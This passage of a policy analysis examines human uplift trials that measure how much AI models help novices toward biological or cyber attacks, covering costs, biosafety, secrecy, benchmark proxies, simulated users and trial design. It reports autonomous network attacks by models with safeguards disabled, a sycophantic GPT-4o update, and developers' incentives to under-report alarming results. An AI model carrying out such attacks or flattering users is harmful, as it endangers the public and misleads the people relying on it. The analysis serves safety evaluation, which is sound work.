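Some quantities also change slowly because they depend mostly on people and laboratories. Examples are the share of novices who can grow cells using only the internet and the share who can join DNA once they have a workable plan. Researchers could measure these rates every year or two and combine them with newer evidence about the quality of the models' advice.

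A company can also act after it releases a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can roll back a model worldwide or restrict particular functions, and it has previously withdrawn a GPT-4o update that it found too flattering. If a trial found serious uplift three months after release, OpenAI could tighten safeguards in the same way. This doesn't work for models whose weights are public, so their developers have the best reason to wait for the result before releasing them.

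Running trials at regular intervals would avoid the need to schedule one around each release. METR declined to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity, but it is piloting regular assessments with OpenAI for a different kind of risk, the dangers of automated AI research and loss of control.

### Money, laboratories and biosafety

Cybersecurity evaluators can often test a model entirely on a computer. But Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in capability in biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

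If all 153 participants in the Active Site trial had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. By comparison, the 18 people in Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview had 16 hours each, or 288 in total, to write their protocols. A laboratory trial also needs equipment, materials and staff to supervise people who have never done such work.

These costs are large for a research group, but they can't be decisive for the richest developers. At an illustrative wage of $25 an hour, paying participants for 24,000 hours would cost $600,000. Even a total ten times as large would be less than 1% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised in March 2026 to invest within a year. That money has several purposes, and one of the main ones is what OpenAI calls AI resilience, which includes support for independent testing.

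Qualified people may be scarcer than money. METR lacked the capacity to test GPT-5.5, which suggests that even well-known evaluators have to choose which models to work on. Few groups have experience with both language models and biological laboratories, and those that do would struggle to run separate trials for several companies at once. This shortage is a reason for companies to share trials, but it does not explain why a company would skip the smaller planning studies.

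Biosafety imposes a firmer limit. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that nobody can test whether a model helps someone build an actual biological weapon. Even a study of whether AI can help people make an influenza virus would often be impossible or inadvisable. No ethics committee should approve an experiment in which an amateur might make a dangerous pathogen.

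Researchers can, however, use a harmless proxy task for many of the steps, as they did in the Active Site and Los Alamos trials. Such studies don't show whether someone could complete the whole project, and some skills may be specific to dangerous organisms. But capability tests, including the question sets companies already rely on, have the same limitations and also leave out the human user and the physical work. These limitations are therefore a stronger reason to reject question sets than to reject uplift studies.

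Companies can also handle ethics review when they choose to. Google DeepMind's own committee on research with human participants reviewed the company's experiments on manipulation. Those experiments tried to change people's beliefs, so the company was willing to expose volunteers to a carefully limited version of the harm it was studying.

### When the results are dangerous to publish

An uplift study can produce information that would help an attacker. A detailed report might reveal which model gives the best advice, how to prompt it and which steps novices can complete with its help. It might also explain why novices failed. When SecureBio and RAND worked out why so many of Active Site's participants had failed to assemble the DNA, they identified mistakes that a future novice could avoid. The product in that trial was harmless, but the same analysis of a dangerous project could help someone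 attempting it.

Secrecy is common in this field. Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on 16 studies, seven of which dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Nine of the 16 were public and four were under review, but the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Companies may therefore have run trials that nobody outside knows about. We can't estimate how many from these three studies, because the sample included academic work on subjects such as education and medicine, and the search for interviewees started from published studies.

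But the danger of publishing a result is not a reason to avoid obtaining it, because a company can use a confidential result to improve its safeguards and can share the details with a government. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including government bodies in Britain and the United States, prefer to keep their full findings private.

The information most useful to outside readers is rarely the most dangerous. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to make a pathogen from the number of participants, their level of training, or each group's success rate and its uncertainty. Anthropic has published average scores and counts of critical failures from its virus trials without publishing the protocols. The institute warns that companies may cite information hazards to limit transparency. That is a plausible reason to withhold a protocol, but not the size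 of a control group.

Running an uplift study carries some risk. Participants may use a model without safeguards, and their conversations could contain advice the company wants to keep from the public. This is a reason to vet participants and secure the records. Companies already accept a similar risk when they give outside experts unrestricted models for red-teaming.

### Small risks and other people's responsibilities

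Some people doubt that language models add enough risk to justify expensive trials. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in a 2024 interview that discussion of existential risk was poorly defined and had little scientific evidence behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute, his criticism covered the claim that language models can generate biological weapons. In 2026, he said warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics".

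Some evidence supports the sceptics. Active Site found no significant advantage for novices who used models from mid-2025, and most differences in RAND's cyberattack trial were not significant either. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told The Irish Times that there was not yet a scientific consensus about the level of risk AI poses in biology.

But the best evidence for this view comes from uplift studies, so it is an odd reason not to run them. If a new model adds little risk, a well-designed trial could help establish that and allow the company to relax restrictions on legitimate research. The existing trials also can't show that the risk is small for models much better than those the participants used.

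The evidence for alarm is also weaker than it sounds. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. This figure combines people who think the risk has already risen with people who only expect it to rise, and it measures opinion rather than uplift.

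Reports of actual misuse don't settle the question. Anthropic did not treat its five cases as evidence that Claude was about to enable a biological attack. The Irish Times also reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, using several AI tools for purposes including designing explosive devices. Nobody knows what these users would have achieved with a search engine and a manual. But the cases make it hard to argue that malicious users aren't interested in such tools.

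Mistral's statement to Axios raises a different objection, that safety depends on the business that deploys the model. This is true of many ordinary risks. A hospital and a games company need different rules for the same model, and the developer can't anticipate every use.

The argument fails for deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads a model to plan an attack is the one deploying it and will not add controls against themselves. A responsible business needs to know how dangerous the model is before it can choose suitable controls. It makes more sense for the developer to run one biological trial and share the result than for a thousand customers to run separate trials of the same model. Mistral also argues that open models allow independent scrutiny. They do make it easier for outsiders to run an uplift study, but someone still has to pay for it, and the weights may be widely copied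 before it is finished.

### No duty to look, and a cost to finding

Companies also skip uplift studies because they don't have to run them. The Future of Life Institute notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions human uplift studies as one of several example methods for evaluating a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, but the institute found no uplift trial of any of their flagship models. A company that pays for a trial takes on an expense its competitors can avoid.

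The lack of a duty helps to explain the shortage of trials but does not justify it. Companies do plenty of other safety work that they don't have to do, such as paying outsiders to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The lack of a duty probably matters most in combination with cost, because an expensive test that nobody requires is easy to drop when time is short.

A bad result could also be expensive for the company. The institute argues that developers have an incentive to choose lenient tests and under-report alarming results, because such results can lead to costly delays. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. The institute does not connect the order to an uplift study, but the order shows that a government may act quickly once it considers a model dangerous.

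Lawsuits give developers another reason to avoid creating written evidence. OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death claims, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. If someone used a model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would want to see any study the developer had done of how much the model helps people cause harm. No company has given this as a reason, so the motive is inferred.

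However, a company could not easily plead ignorance if it had already told the public that its model might help novices build biological weapons. By classifying the model as a precaution, the company has already made most of the damaging admission. A trial could make that admission more specific, but it could also show that the company took the risk seriously and chose its safeguards accordingly. Amazon changed its model before release because of uplift it found in the radiological domain, which is presumably easier to defend than never having tested for it.

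A company that has promised to stop work if its models become too dangerous might avoid an uplift trial, because a bad result would force it to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause on its own, but now makes even considering a pause depend partly on what its competitors do. Weaker promises give companies less reason to avoid trials, but they also make the results less useful, because a company can find serious uplift and continue anyway.

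It is unclear which effect is larger. Anthropic published its controlled trial of Mythos 5 after weakening its promise, so the change did not end its uplift studies. But Anthropic already ran more of these studies than any other company, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how the others will respond.

### Companies that report no dangerous-capability tests

Most of these reasons make sense only for companies that already test their models extensively. OpenAI can argue that it has classified GPT-6.2 as High, added safeguards and gathered enough evidence from cheaper tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai can't make the same argument, because the Future of Life Institute found no published biological test results or safety frameworks from any of them. Without a framework, a company has no stated threshold that an uplift study could help it apply.

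The practical difficulties of a human trial, such as cost and timing, can't explain why these companies don't report question-based tests either. Running a model through a set of questions requires no laboratory, volunteers or ethics committee. A company could do it in the few weeks before a release and publish the score without revealing the questions.

Z.ai said in its survey answers that its technical safety team has at least ten people and works on immediate problems with its products, such as preventing users from bypassing safeguards. It did not commission any outside safety tests of its flagship model before release. It said it had not published its plan for keeping advanced AI under control because the field was developing rapidly and there were still many uncertainties. That is understandable for a small team, but when a developer is unsure how to prevent harm, it is more important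 to measure how much its systems could help people cause it.

Regulators' priorities may also matter. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese standard on the security of generative AI. The standard covers training data, models and safety assessments but, according to the institute, does not mention the risks of the most advanced systems. A company that follows such guidance could consider its safety work complete without testing for biological misuse.

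But a company's silence is weak evidence of its reasons. The institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. DeepSeek may have run tests that it can't discuss, or it may not have run any.

xAI is in an intermediate position. It publishes a safety framework and the results of question sets, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. An uplift study would therefore add little to xAI's decisions for almost the opposite reason to OpenAI's. OpenAI has already put safeguards in place for the High threshold, whereas xAI has not said what it would do if it found that a model had crossed one.

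## Can cheaper tests take the place of human trials?

A company that can't run a human trial for every model can still run capability tests on every version, because they need no volunteers. Whether these tests make a trial unnecessary depends mostly on the result. A low score can be strong evidence that a model gives little uplift, but a high score is usually weak evidence that it gives a lot.

### When a low score is enough

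Developers who rely on a low score are using an argument with three premises:

1. People of a certain kind cannot cause the harm without completing a certain step, and they cannot complete it with existing tools.
2. A model that could get them through this step would pass a certain test.
3. The model fails the test.

The model therefore cannot get these people through the step, so it does not enable them to cause the harm. The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be too. The Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessments rely on this argument. They test whether a model could remove an obstacle such as a lack of laboratory skill.

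In practice, a few people can usually complete the step unaided. Suppose that 1% of novices can do the laboratory work, with or without the model. Even with perfect help on everything else, at most 1% can complete the whole project, so the difference D must be less than one percentage point. The ratio U could still be large. If only one in 20 of those who can do the laboratory work would manage the rest unaided, the success rate without the model is 0.05%, and perfect help with the rest would make U = 20. The argument therefore shows that the model adds few successes per attempt, which is reassuring for most crimes but less reassuring for a crime that could start an epidemic.

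The premises are harder to establish than the logic. Someone who can't do a step may be able to avoid it, for example by recruiting a person who can. A model that fails every practical test might still greatly help a trained technician with planning, since the technician can already do the laboratory work. A model may also help people do something it can't do alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam than the best model did alone, although some participants had found the questions online.

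The second premise also depends on good elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it is difficult to show with confidence that a system can't do a dangerous task, because performance varies so much with the examples and prompts in a test.

A simpler comparison may be enough for a model behind the frontier. If the model consistently scores below one the developer has already judged safe, it probably adds no more risk, provided that the earlier judgement was right. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate testing even when a model's ordinary scores are lower.

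### What a high score leaves open

Once a model passes the test, the argument has a false premise and supports no conclusion about uplift. Models passed question sets in biology some time ago. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own private sets, on which experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first beat the biology experts in 2024, and later models have scored far higher than the experts. A developer can switch to a harder test, but the same problem will arise when a model passes that one. When experts can't name any remaining bottleneck, the Frontier Model Forum suggests simulating a large part of the attack, which can mean a trial with novices.

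It is tempting to turn the argument around and conclude that a model that passes must give large uplift. This is a mistake, because the second premise states only that a helpful model would pass, not that every model that passes is helpful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model gives novices serious uplift, and that every model that does so passes the test. If only 20% of the other models pass, then a pass raises the chance of serious uplift to

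0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68%

If 90% of the other models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous to only 32%. So as more models pass a test, passing it becomes weaker evidence of danger.

In Amazon's study, the model exceeded Gupta and colleagues' threshold for expert-level instruction in all four domains, but they confirmed material uplift in only one. A company that made the mistake of treating expert-level instruction as proof of uplift would have raised an alarm about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that the rest of the study did not support.

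High scores and large uplift can occur together, so it would be just as wrong to dismiss high scores because Active Site's novices gained no significant advantage in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The fivefold figure is a ratio for written protocols, so it doesn't give the difference D.

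### Asking experts how much a model helps

Some companies use red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model and then score how much it would help an attacker. Gupta and colleagues think this is valuable for finding weaknesses and proving that a dangerous ability exists, but they don't think it can show by itself how much more a model helps non-experts in general than public tools do. To estimate that, an expert has to imagine what a novice would do with the model and without it. In the Active Site trial, experts overestimated how often novices would succeed, both with and without a model.

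Experts seem to judge uplift better from what novices produce than from the model's instruction. In Amazon's study, experts rated the model's instruction almost the same for chemical and radiological weapons, although only the radiological domain showed material uplift. They rated the plans that novices had made with the model differently, and their lowest average estimate of the chance of delivering the weapon was 23% for radiological plans and 11% for chemical ones. This single comparison doesn't prove that grading plans is reliable. A company also has to recruit novices to get such plans, and by the time it has them, it has done much of the work of a controlled trial.

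Expert scoring is therefore most useful for choosing which domains and steps to study further. It would be more informative if the experts graded material from the model alongside material that someone had gathered with a search engine, without knowing which was which.

### Language models in place of users

A company could replace its volunteers with language models instructed to behave like novices. This would measure uplift only if the simulated novices succeeded about as often as real ones, both with the model under study and without it.

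*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users on a harmless job, customer service for an online shop. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled requests, such as returning an order, from either real people or a language model playing the customer. When the researchers changed only the model that played the customer, GPT-4o's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The comparison with real people used 18 tasks covering the full range of difficulty, on which GPT-4o had succeeded with simulated customers half the time on average. With real customers in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. On tasks where GPT-4o had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with real ones 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers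 60% of the time, it succeeded with real ones only 39.0% of the time.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. They classed a task as hardest if GPT-4o failed it five times out of five, which would happen about a third of the time even if the model's true success rate on the task were 20%. This selection effect can't easily explain the gap on the moderate tasks. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers predicted results less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so a simulation may represent some kinds of user much better than others.

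Simulating a novice is harder still, because a language model keeps all its knowledge when it plays one. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research in which simulated users had "superhuman" knowledge and simply telling a model to act human worked badly. *KnowSim* (2026) describes some simulators that start with a profile of what the user knows but can't update it during the conversation, whereas a real novice may learn a great deal from a long conversation with a chatbot.

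Either fault would make a dangerous model look safer. Suppose that a model raises real novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, so U = 5. If the simulated novices know too much and succeed 15% of the time without the model, but still 25% of the time with it, U = 1.7. If they start at the correct 5% but learn too little and reach only 10% with the model, U = 2.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study, even with random assignment, because the groups may differ in ways other than the treatment. A real participant remains the same person whichever group they join, but a simulated participant is defined only by its prompt, so telling it that it has an expert assistant may also change the kind of person it imitates.

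Simulations of persuasion have had some success. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated changes of opinion did not differ significantly from those of matched people, but only when the simulations started from realistic opinions. Researchers would have to survey real people to learn those opinions. For now, simulated users are better suited to rehearsing a trial, for example by finding confusing instructions before volunteers arrive.

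### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running human trials occasionally and using benchmark scores to estimate uplift for the models in between. They propose a regression, a formula whose coefficients researchers estimate from past results:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks. Each coefficient β is the predicted change in U when the score on its benchmark rises by one point and the other scores stay the same. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from models already tested in human trials, then enter a new model's scores to predict its uplift. The company would run a new trial if the prediction crossed a set threshold, and otherwise only as a spot check.

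Vaccaro and colleagues propose this as a first step and do not fit the formula to data. Fitting it to the trials in their review would be difficult, because only five of the nine studies report a value of U. Those five give nine values, from 0.94 to 2.5, for five named models and the 2023 models in RAND's experiment, which makes roughly six sets of benchmark scores. A regression with a constant and five benchmarks would normally reproduce the average U for each of the six exactly, even if the benchmark scores were random numbers, so the fit would be no evidence that the formula could predict U for the next model.

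One solution is to use fewer predictors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into a single capability score, which would leave only one coefficient to estimate besides the constant. But much of the variation in U doesn't come from the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in three of the studies, with values of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. Its benchmark scores are the same in all three, so no combination of them can explain the differences, which span half the range of all nine values.

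The standard deviation of those three values is about 0.4. If other trials vary as much, the 95% interval around a prediction based on nine values would extend at least one unit in either direction. If the predicted U were 2, the true value could then be anywhere from 1 (no uplift) to 3 (a threefold improvement).

Later studies bring the number of trials with a usable ratio to about a dozen, but the trials measure very different things, including scores for written plans, accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory. In two of the largest, participants could choose among several models, so it isn't clear which model's benchmark scores belong in the formula.

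The newest developer trial would be even harder to include. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes a small study in which novices used either Reflection's model, Beam, or another company's, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Those with Beam produced fewer plans that scored above zero. The study doesn't give a value of U because it compared Beam with another model, not with existing tools. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but a small study without an internet-only group is weak evidence for that.

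Leaving out the four studies without a value of U would also bias the formula, probably making the average uplift look too large, because none of them found a significant effect. A company would most want a prediction for a model stronger than any in the data, but at that level many benchmark scores are close to 100% and can barely rise further.

To fit the formula reliably, researchers would need many trials of different models with the same task, kind of participants and baseline. Anthropic's virus-protocol trials come closest to this. In them, U rose from 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, then fell to about 1.7 for the much stronger Mythos Preview.

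Cybersecurity has more detailed benchmarks, but their scores are also hard to turn into estimates of uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate the uplift from current models. Developers often publish only an overall score, so the researchers had to work out which tasks a model could probably solve. They couldn't just rank the tasks by how long people take to solve them, because a model that solves a 40-minute task may still fail at a shorter one.

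### When the model does most of the work

Tests of a model working alone become more useful as people hand over more of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues define a second ratio, S, for whether a person and a model achieve more together than either does separately:

S = (performance of the person with AI) / (performance of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better)

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, access to models raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, so U was about 4. Models alone averaged 41.1%, so S was about 1, and the models' own score would have closely predicted how well people did with them. But S was about 0.5 relative to the best model on the molecular biology test, and about 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. A model's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what its users will achieve.

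In cybersecurity, AI models may be able to carry out attacks with almost no human help. In April 2026, AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. In December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defenses. Both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

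AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But a user with an unrestricted version would have little to do except start it, as in RAND's test of Claude Code, so the model's own success rate becomes the main measure of risk. The result is also limited because AISI had switched off the safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error made protected systems easier to reach. These limits concern the safeguards and the target, so AISI would learn more about them from a more realistic network than from a trial with novices. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

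Even if a model can carry out an attack alone, researchers still need to know what share of novices can get an unrestricted version, give it a workable goal and leave it to run. Multiplying that share by the model's success rate when it works alone gives the minimum share of novices who will succeed. If half of novices can set the model running and it succeeds 90% of the time, at least 45% of novices will succeed. If safeguards reduce the share who can set it running to 1%, the minimum falls to 0.9%. Researchers could estimate this share with a short study of whether people can get access and start the program, without watching them attempt an attack for eight hours.

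A full human trial could still show what a skilled attacker adds. AISI thought a person steering the models might improve their results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes the same Hack The Box competition that an earlier news report cited as evidence that AI held back less skilled teams. Its figures suggest instead that less skilled teams gained more from AI. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, and the best human-only team beat the best team with AI. The two reports may use different measures. Neither can show who gains most, because the organisers didn't assign AI at random.

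Biology is different because someone has to handle physical materials. Robots can already do some of this work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes three experiments in which a laboratory robot joined pieces of harmless DNA using programs written by a language model. DNA sequencing confirmed that all three succeeded. The model's programs often contained errors at first, but it corrected them using the error messages. Many of Active Site's novices failed at a similar task. But a robot doesn't remove the physical obstacle for an amateur, who would need to obtain the machine and the right materials instead of learning to do the work by hand.

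Tests of written planning need human participants less than tests of laboratory work do. The protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone had about as many critical failures as those that PhD biologists wrote with its help. For a model like this, a company could reasonably replace some of its planning trials with tests of the model alone and spend the money on laboratory trials, where the user's skill is harder to leave out.

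### A rule for choosing

A cheaper test can replace a human trial when nothing the user does could plausibly change the result. The table applies this rule to the main cases.

| Result of the cheap test | What the user still has to do | Is a human trial needed? |
|---|---|---|
| After serious elicitation, the model fails at a step that the user can neither do nor avoid | The step itself | No, the model adds few successes |
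| The model is consistently weaker than one with good evidence of low risk, and has no new kind of ability | The same as with the older model | No, the earlier evidence still applies |
| The model completes the whole operation in realistic conditions | Get access and start it | Only a short study of access and safeguards |
| The model passes tests of some steps | Choose good advice, carry it out and complete the other steps | Yes |

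The strongest models' results in biology mostly belong in the last row, because even if a model answers every written question correctly, the user still has to do the laboratory work. Zero Energy comes close to the third row, but its network has no human defenders, so it is not yet a realistic target.

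## What would a sound uplift study have to look like?

A company that needs a human trial should begin with a threat scenario, a written description of the attacker's skills, equipment, money, time and aim. Researchers can test, at least in part, whether a model helps a biology student with a small budget and three months to build a weapon, but whether it helps people in general build weapons is too broad a question for an experiment.

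The scenario determines many later choices, including what to measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that for some attackers, it is enough to record whether participants succeed within a time limit. For an attacker who needs a certain quantity of a substance, researchers should measure how much of a harmless substitute participants can make.

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a profile of an imaginary attacker, a fixed target and weapon, a budget and a list of stages to plan. This made the plans within each domain easy to compare, but each domain had only one scenario. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

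### Participants who resemble the attacker

Actual attackers won't volunteer, so researchers have to recruit substitutes with similar knowledge. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of education in most domains. They excluded people with no scientific training, who could not act on a model's advice, and people with a lot of it, who could already plan an attack. To find suitable participants, the team invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study.

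These limits suit a threshold about novices, but one argument for the upper limit is mistaken. Gupta and colleagues think including experts would inflate the measured effect. If researchers assign people at random, however, each group gets about the same share of experts, so their existing skill doesn't count as uplift. Experts who would succeed anyway have little room to improve, so including them would more likely shrink the average effect. A better reason to leave them out is that they belong in a separate study. A company would need one for a threshold about experts, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

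Volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would. Researchers can pay them for success, but this gives people without the model a reason to cheat.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 recommendations for trials of this kind. One is to measure participants' knowledge of the subject and their skill with AI before assigning them to groups. For studies with fewer than 500 people, the paper advises researchers to sort participants by these measures and randomise within each level. Otherwise, one group could end up with most of the skilled AI users by chance.

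### People alone, the model alone, and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions, in which people attempt the task with ordinary tools, the model attempts it alone, and other people attempt it with the model. The hypothetical success rates below show why a study should also test the model alone.

| People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Likely explanation |
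|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 60% | The model does the work and people pass it on |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | People get less out of the model than it can do alone |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | People and the model make up for each other's weaknesses |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | The model adds nothing |

Without the second column, the middle two rows would look much alike, with U = 3 and U = 4. But where the model alone succeeds 60% of the time, uplift could double as soon as users learn to leave the work to it, a gain they couldn't get that way where the model alone succeeds only 10% of the time.

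The model-only condition is easy to run because it needs no volunteers. Researchers can run the model dozens of times on the same task and mix its answers with the participants' before grading. In laboratory work, though, the model can usually complete only the written part.

Most studies combine two kinds of help, writing a new plan and improving an existing one, but Amazon's study measured them separately. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so a study of only one kind of help would have been misleading. To measure help with revision properly, a study also needs a group of people who revise their plans without the model, which Amazon's study lacked.

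### What researchers find difficult

The RAND-led interviews with 16 practitioners, published in May 2026, are the best account of what goes wrong in practice. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues grouped the problems into nine difficulties and collected nine kinds of remedy, several of which address more than one difficulty.

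| Difficulty | What can go wrong | Main remedies suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The task is unrealistic or covers only one route to harm | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Control conditions | Nobody agrees what "without AI" means | Common conventions for controls and baselines |
| Recruitment | The relevant people are unavailable or expensive | Studying staggered product launches; pilots with AI agents |
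| Skill with AI | Some participants use the model much better than others | Measuring skill, training participants |
| Changes to the model | The model at the end differs from the one at the start | Fixed, labelled versions |
| Interference | The control group uses AI or learns from people who do | Separation, monitoring, technical blocks |
| Expectations | People behave differently because they know they have AI | Statistical analysis afterwards |
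| Documentation | Secrecy hides how the study worked | Advisory boards, restricted access to details |
| Interpretation | Readers apply the result to later models or other users | Shared tasks and baselines, clearer records |

Most of these difficulties, apart from changes to the model, also arise in medical or economic trials, but AI makes some of them much harder to manage. The interviewees proposed most of the remedies, and nobody has yet shown how well they work together.

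#### Control groups that already use AI

An uplift study can't easily keep AI away from its control group, as a drug trial usually can with a drug, because most participants have a chatbot on their phones. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, but 30% of the control group secretly use an equally good one. The control group then succeeds 11% of the time, and the measured uplift, the ratio of the two groups' success rates, falls from 5 to about 2.3.

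The interviewees suggested giving the control group restricted laptops, blocking websites and keeping the groups apart. Another idea was an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing their payment or facing another penalty.

Some also suggested removing participants who broke the rules, but this can create a new bias. If the weakest participants are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves an unusually strong control group and hides some of the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using an intention-to-treat analysis as the main analysis, which keeps everyone in their original group. Researchers can then estimate separately how much the model helped those who followed the rules. Neither analysis can fully correct for widespread AI use in the control group, so preventing it matters more.

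A fair control group may be hard to define, because many search engines and workplaces now include AI. Comparing a new model's users with people who use today's AI tools measures what the model adds to existing help. If the control group has no AI, the study comes closer to measuring the total help AI gives, which matters for thresholds that use a past baseline, such as 2021. A company that can afford both control groups should use both. The AI-free group is still an imperfect substitute for people in 2021, because people who rely on a chatbot every day may have become worse at working without one.

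Participants also know which group they are in. Those without AI might get discouraged, which would exaggerate uplift, or work harder to prove themselves, which would understate it. Recording how long people spend on the task would at least show whether effort differed between the groups.

#### Models that change during the study

One interviewee noticed that a publicly available model had begun refusing more requests after their team started designing an experiment. The version they had planned to study was no longer available. Providers can also change the safety filters, hidden instructions or software tools around a model without telling its users.

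If participants in the same study use different versions of an AI system, the result may not be accurate for any version. For example, if half the participants use the old version and 25% of them succeed, while the other half use a new version that refuses and 5% succeed, the study will report a success rate of 15%. A change that affects everyone equally distorts the comparison between groups less, but the study then measures the effect of a changing product.

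The version held fixed for the study should therefore include the filters and tools as well as the model. An outside team that can't arrange this could at least ask the model the same test questions every week, which would reveal some changes. The study should also run both groups over the same period, so that changes outside the study affect them equally.

#### Unequal skill with AI

An interviewee from an AI company thought that a person who had never used generative AI would gain little from it on a task, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore underestimate the uplift the same model will give them once they have more practice.

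Suppose only 20% of participants know how to use a model well. The model raises their success rate from 5% to 45% but doesn't help anyone else. The average success rate with the model is 13%, so U = 2.6. If everyone learned to use it equally well, U would be 9.

Researchers can respond by training participants, but if only the AI group is trained, the trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of the training. The control group should therefore get equally long training in ordinary research methods. Training only half of the AI group would be better still, because it would give separate estimates for today's casual users and for more practised attackers. Training should cover when to trust the model as well as how to write prompts, since novices in earlier trials sometimes did worse than the model alone.

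### Which version of the model to test

Participants should get the version of the model that the attacker in the scenario could get. Elicitation matters as much as in a capability test, so before the trial, specialists should find out which software tools, instructions and amounts of computing time make the model most useful, and then fix that set-up for everyone. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend planning for further training of the model and repeated use, and varying such factors where possible.

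Apart from the AI, the two groups' computer systems should be as similar as possible. If the AI group also gets a better way to organise its notes, some of the apparent uplift may come from that.

Ideally, one group would use the model with its safeguards and another would use it without them. The difference between their results would show how much the safeguards reduce uplift for ordinary participants. A third group adds to the cost, so a company might instead run the main trial without safeguards and separately test how many people can get past them.

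Multiplying the two results works only if the people who get past the safeguards gain about as much as everyone else. If 5% get through and the unrestricted model raises success by 20 percentage points on average, the expected gain is one point. But if those 5% are skilled users who would each gain 60 points, the expected gain is three. The company should therefore measure both quantities in people with similar skills.

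A trial of a model without safeguards also needs some exceptions to ordinary research practice. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests offering the control group access to the AI after the study. That is fair to participants in a study of writing or education, but it would be a bad idea with an unrestricted model that can discuss weapons.

### Harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones

A proxy task has to be harmless but require skills similar to an attacker's. After their laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed five requirements, in order of importance. The task should be:

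- safe, even if participants make mistakes;
- hard enough that few or no people can complete it without AI;
- representative of something the attacker would have to do;
- divided into stages that people can attempt separately;
- possible to score with little personal judgement.

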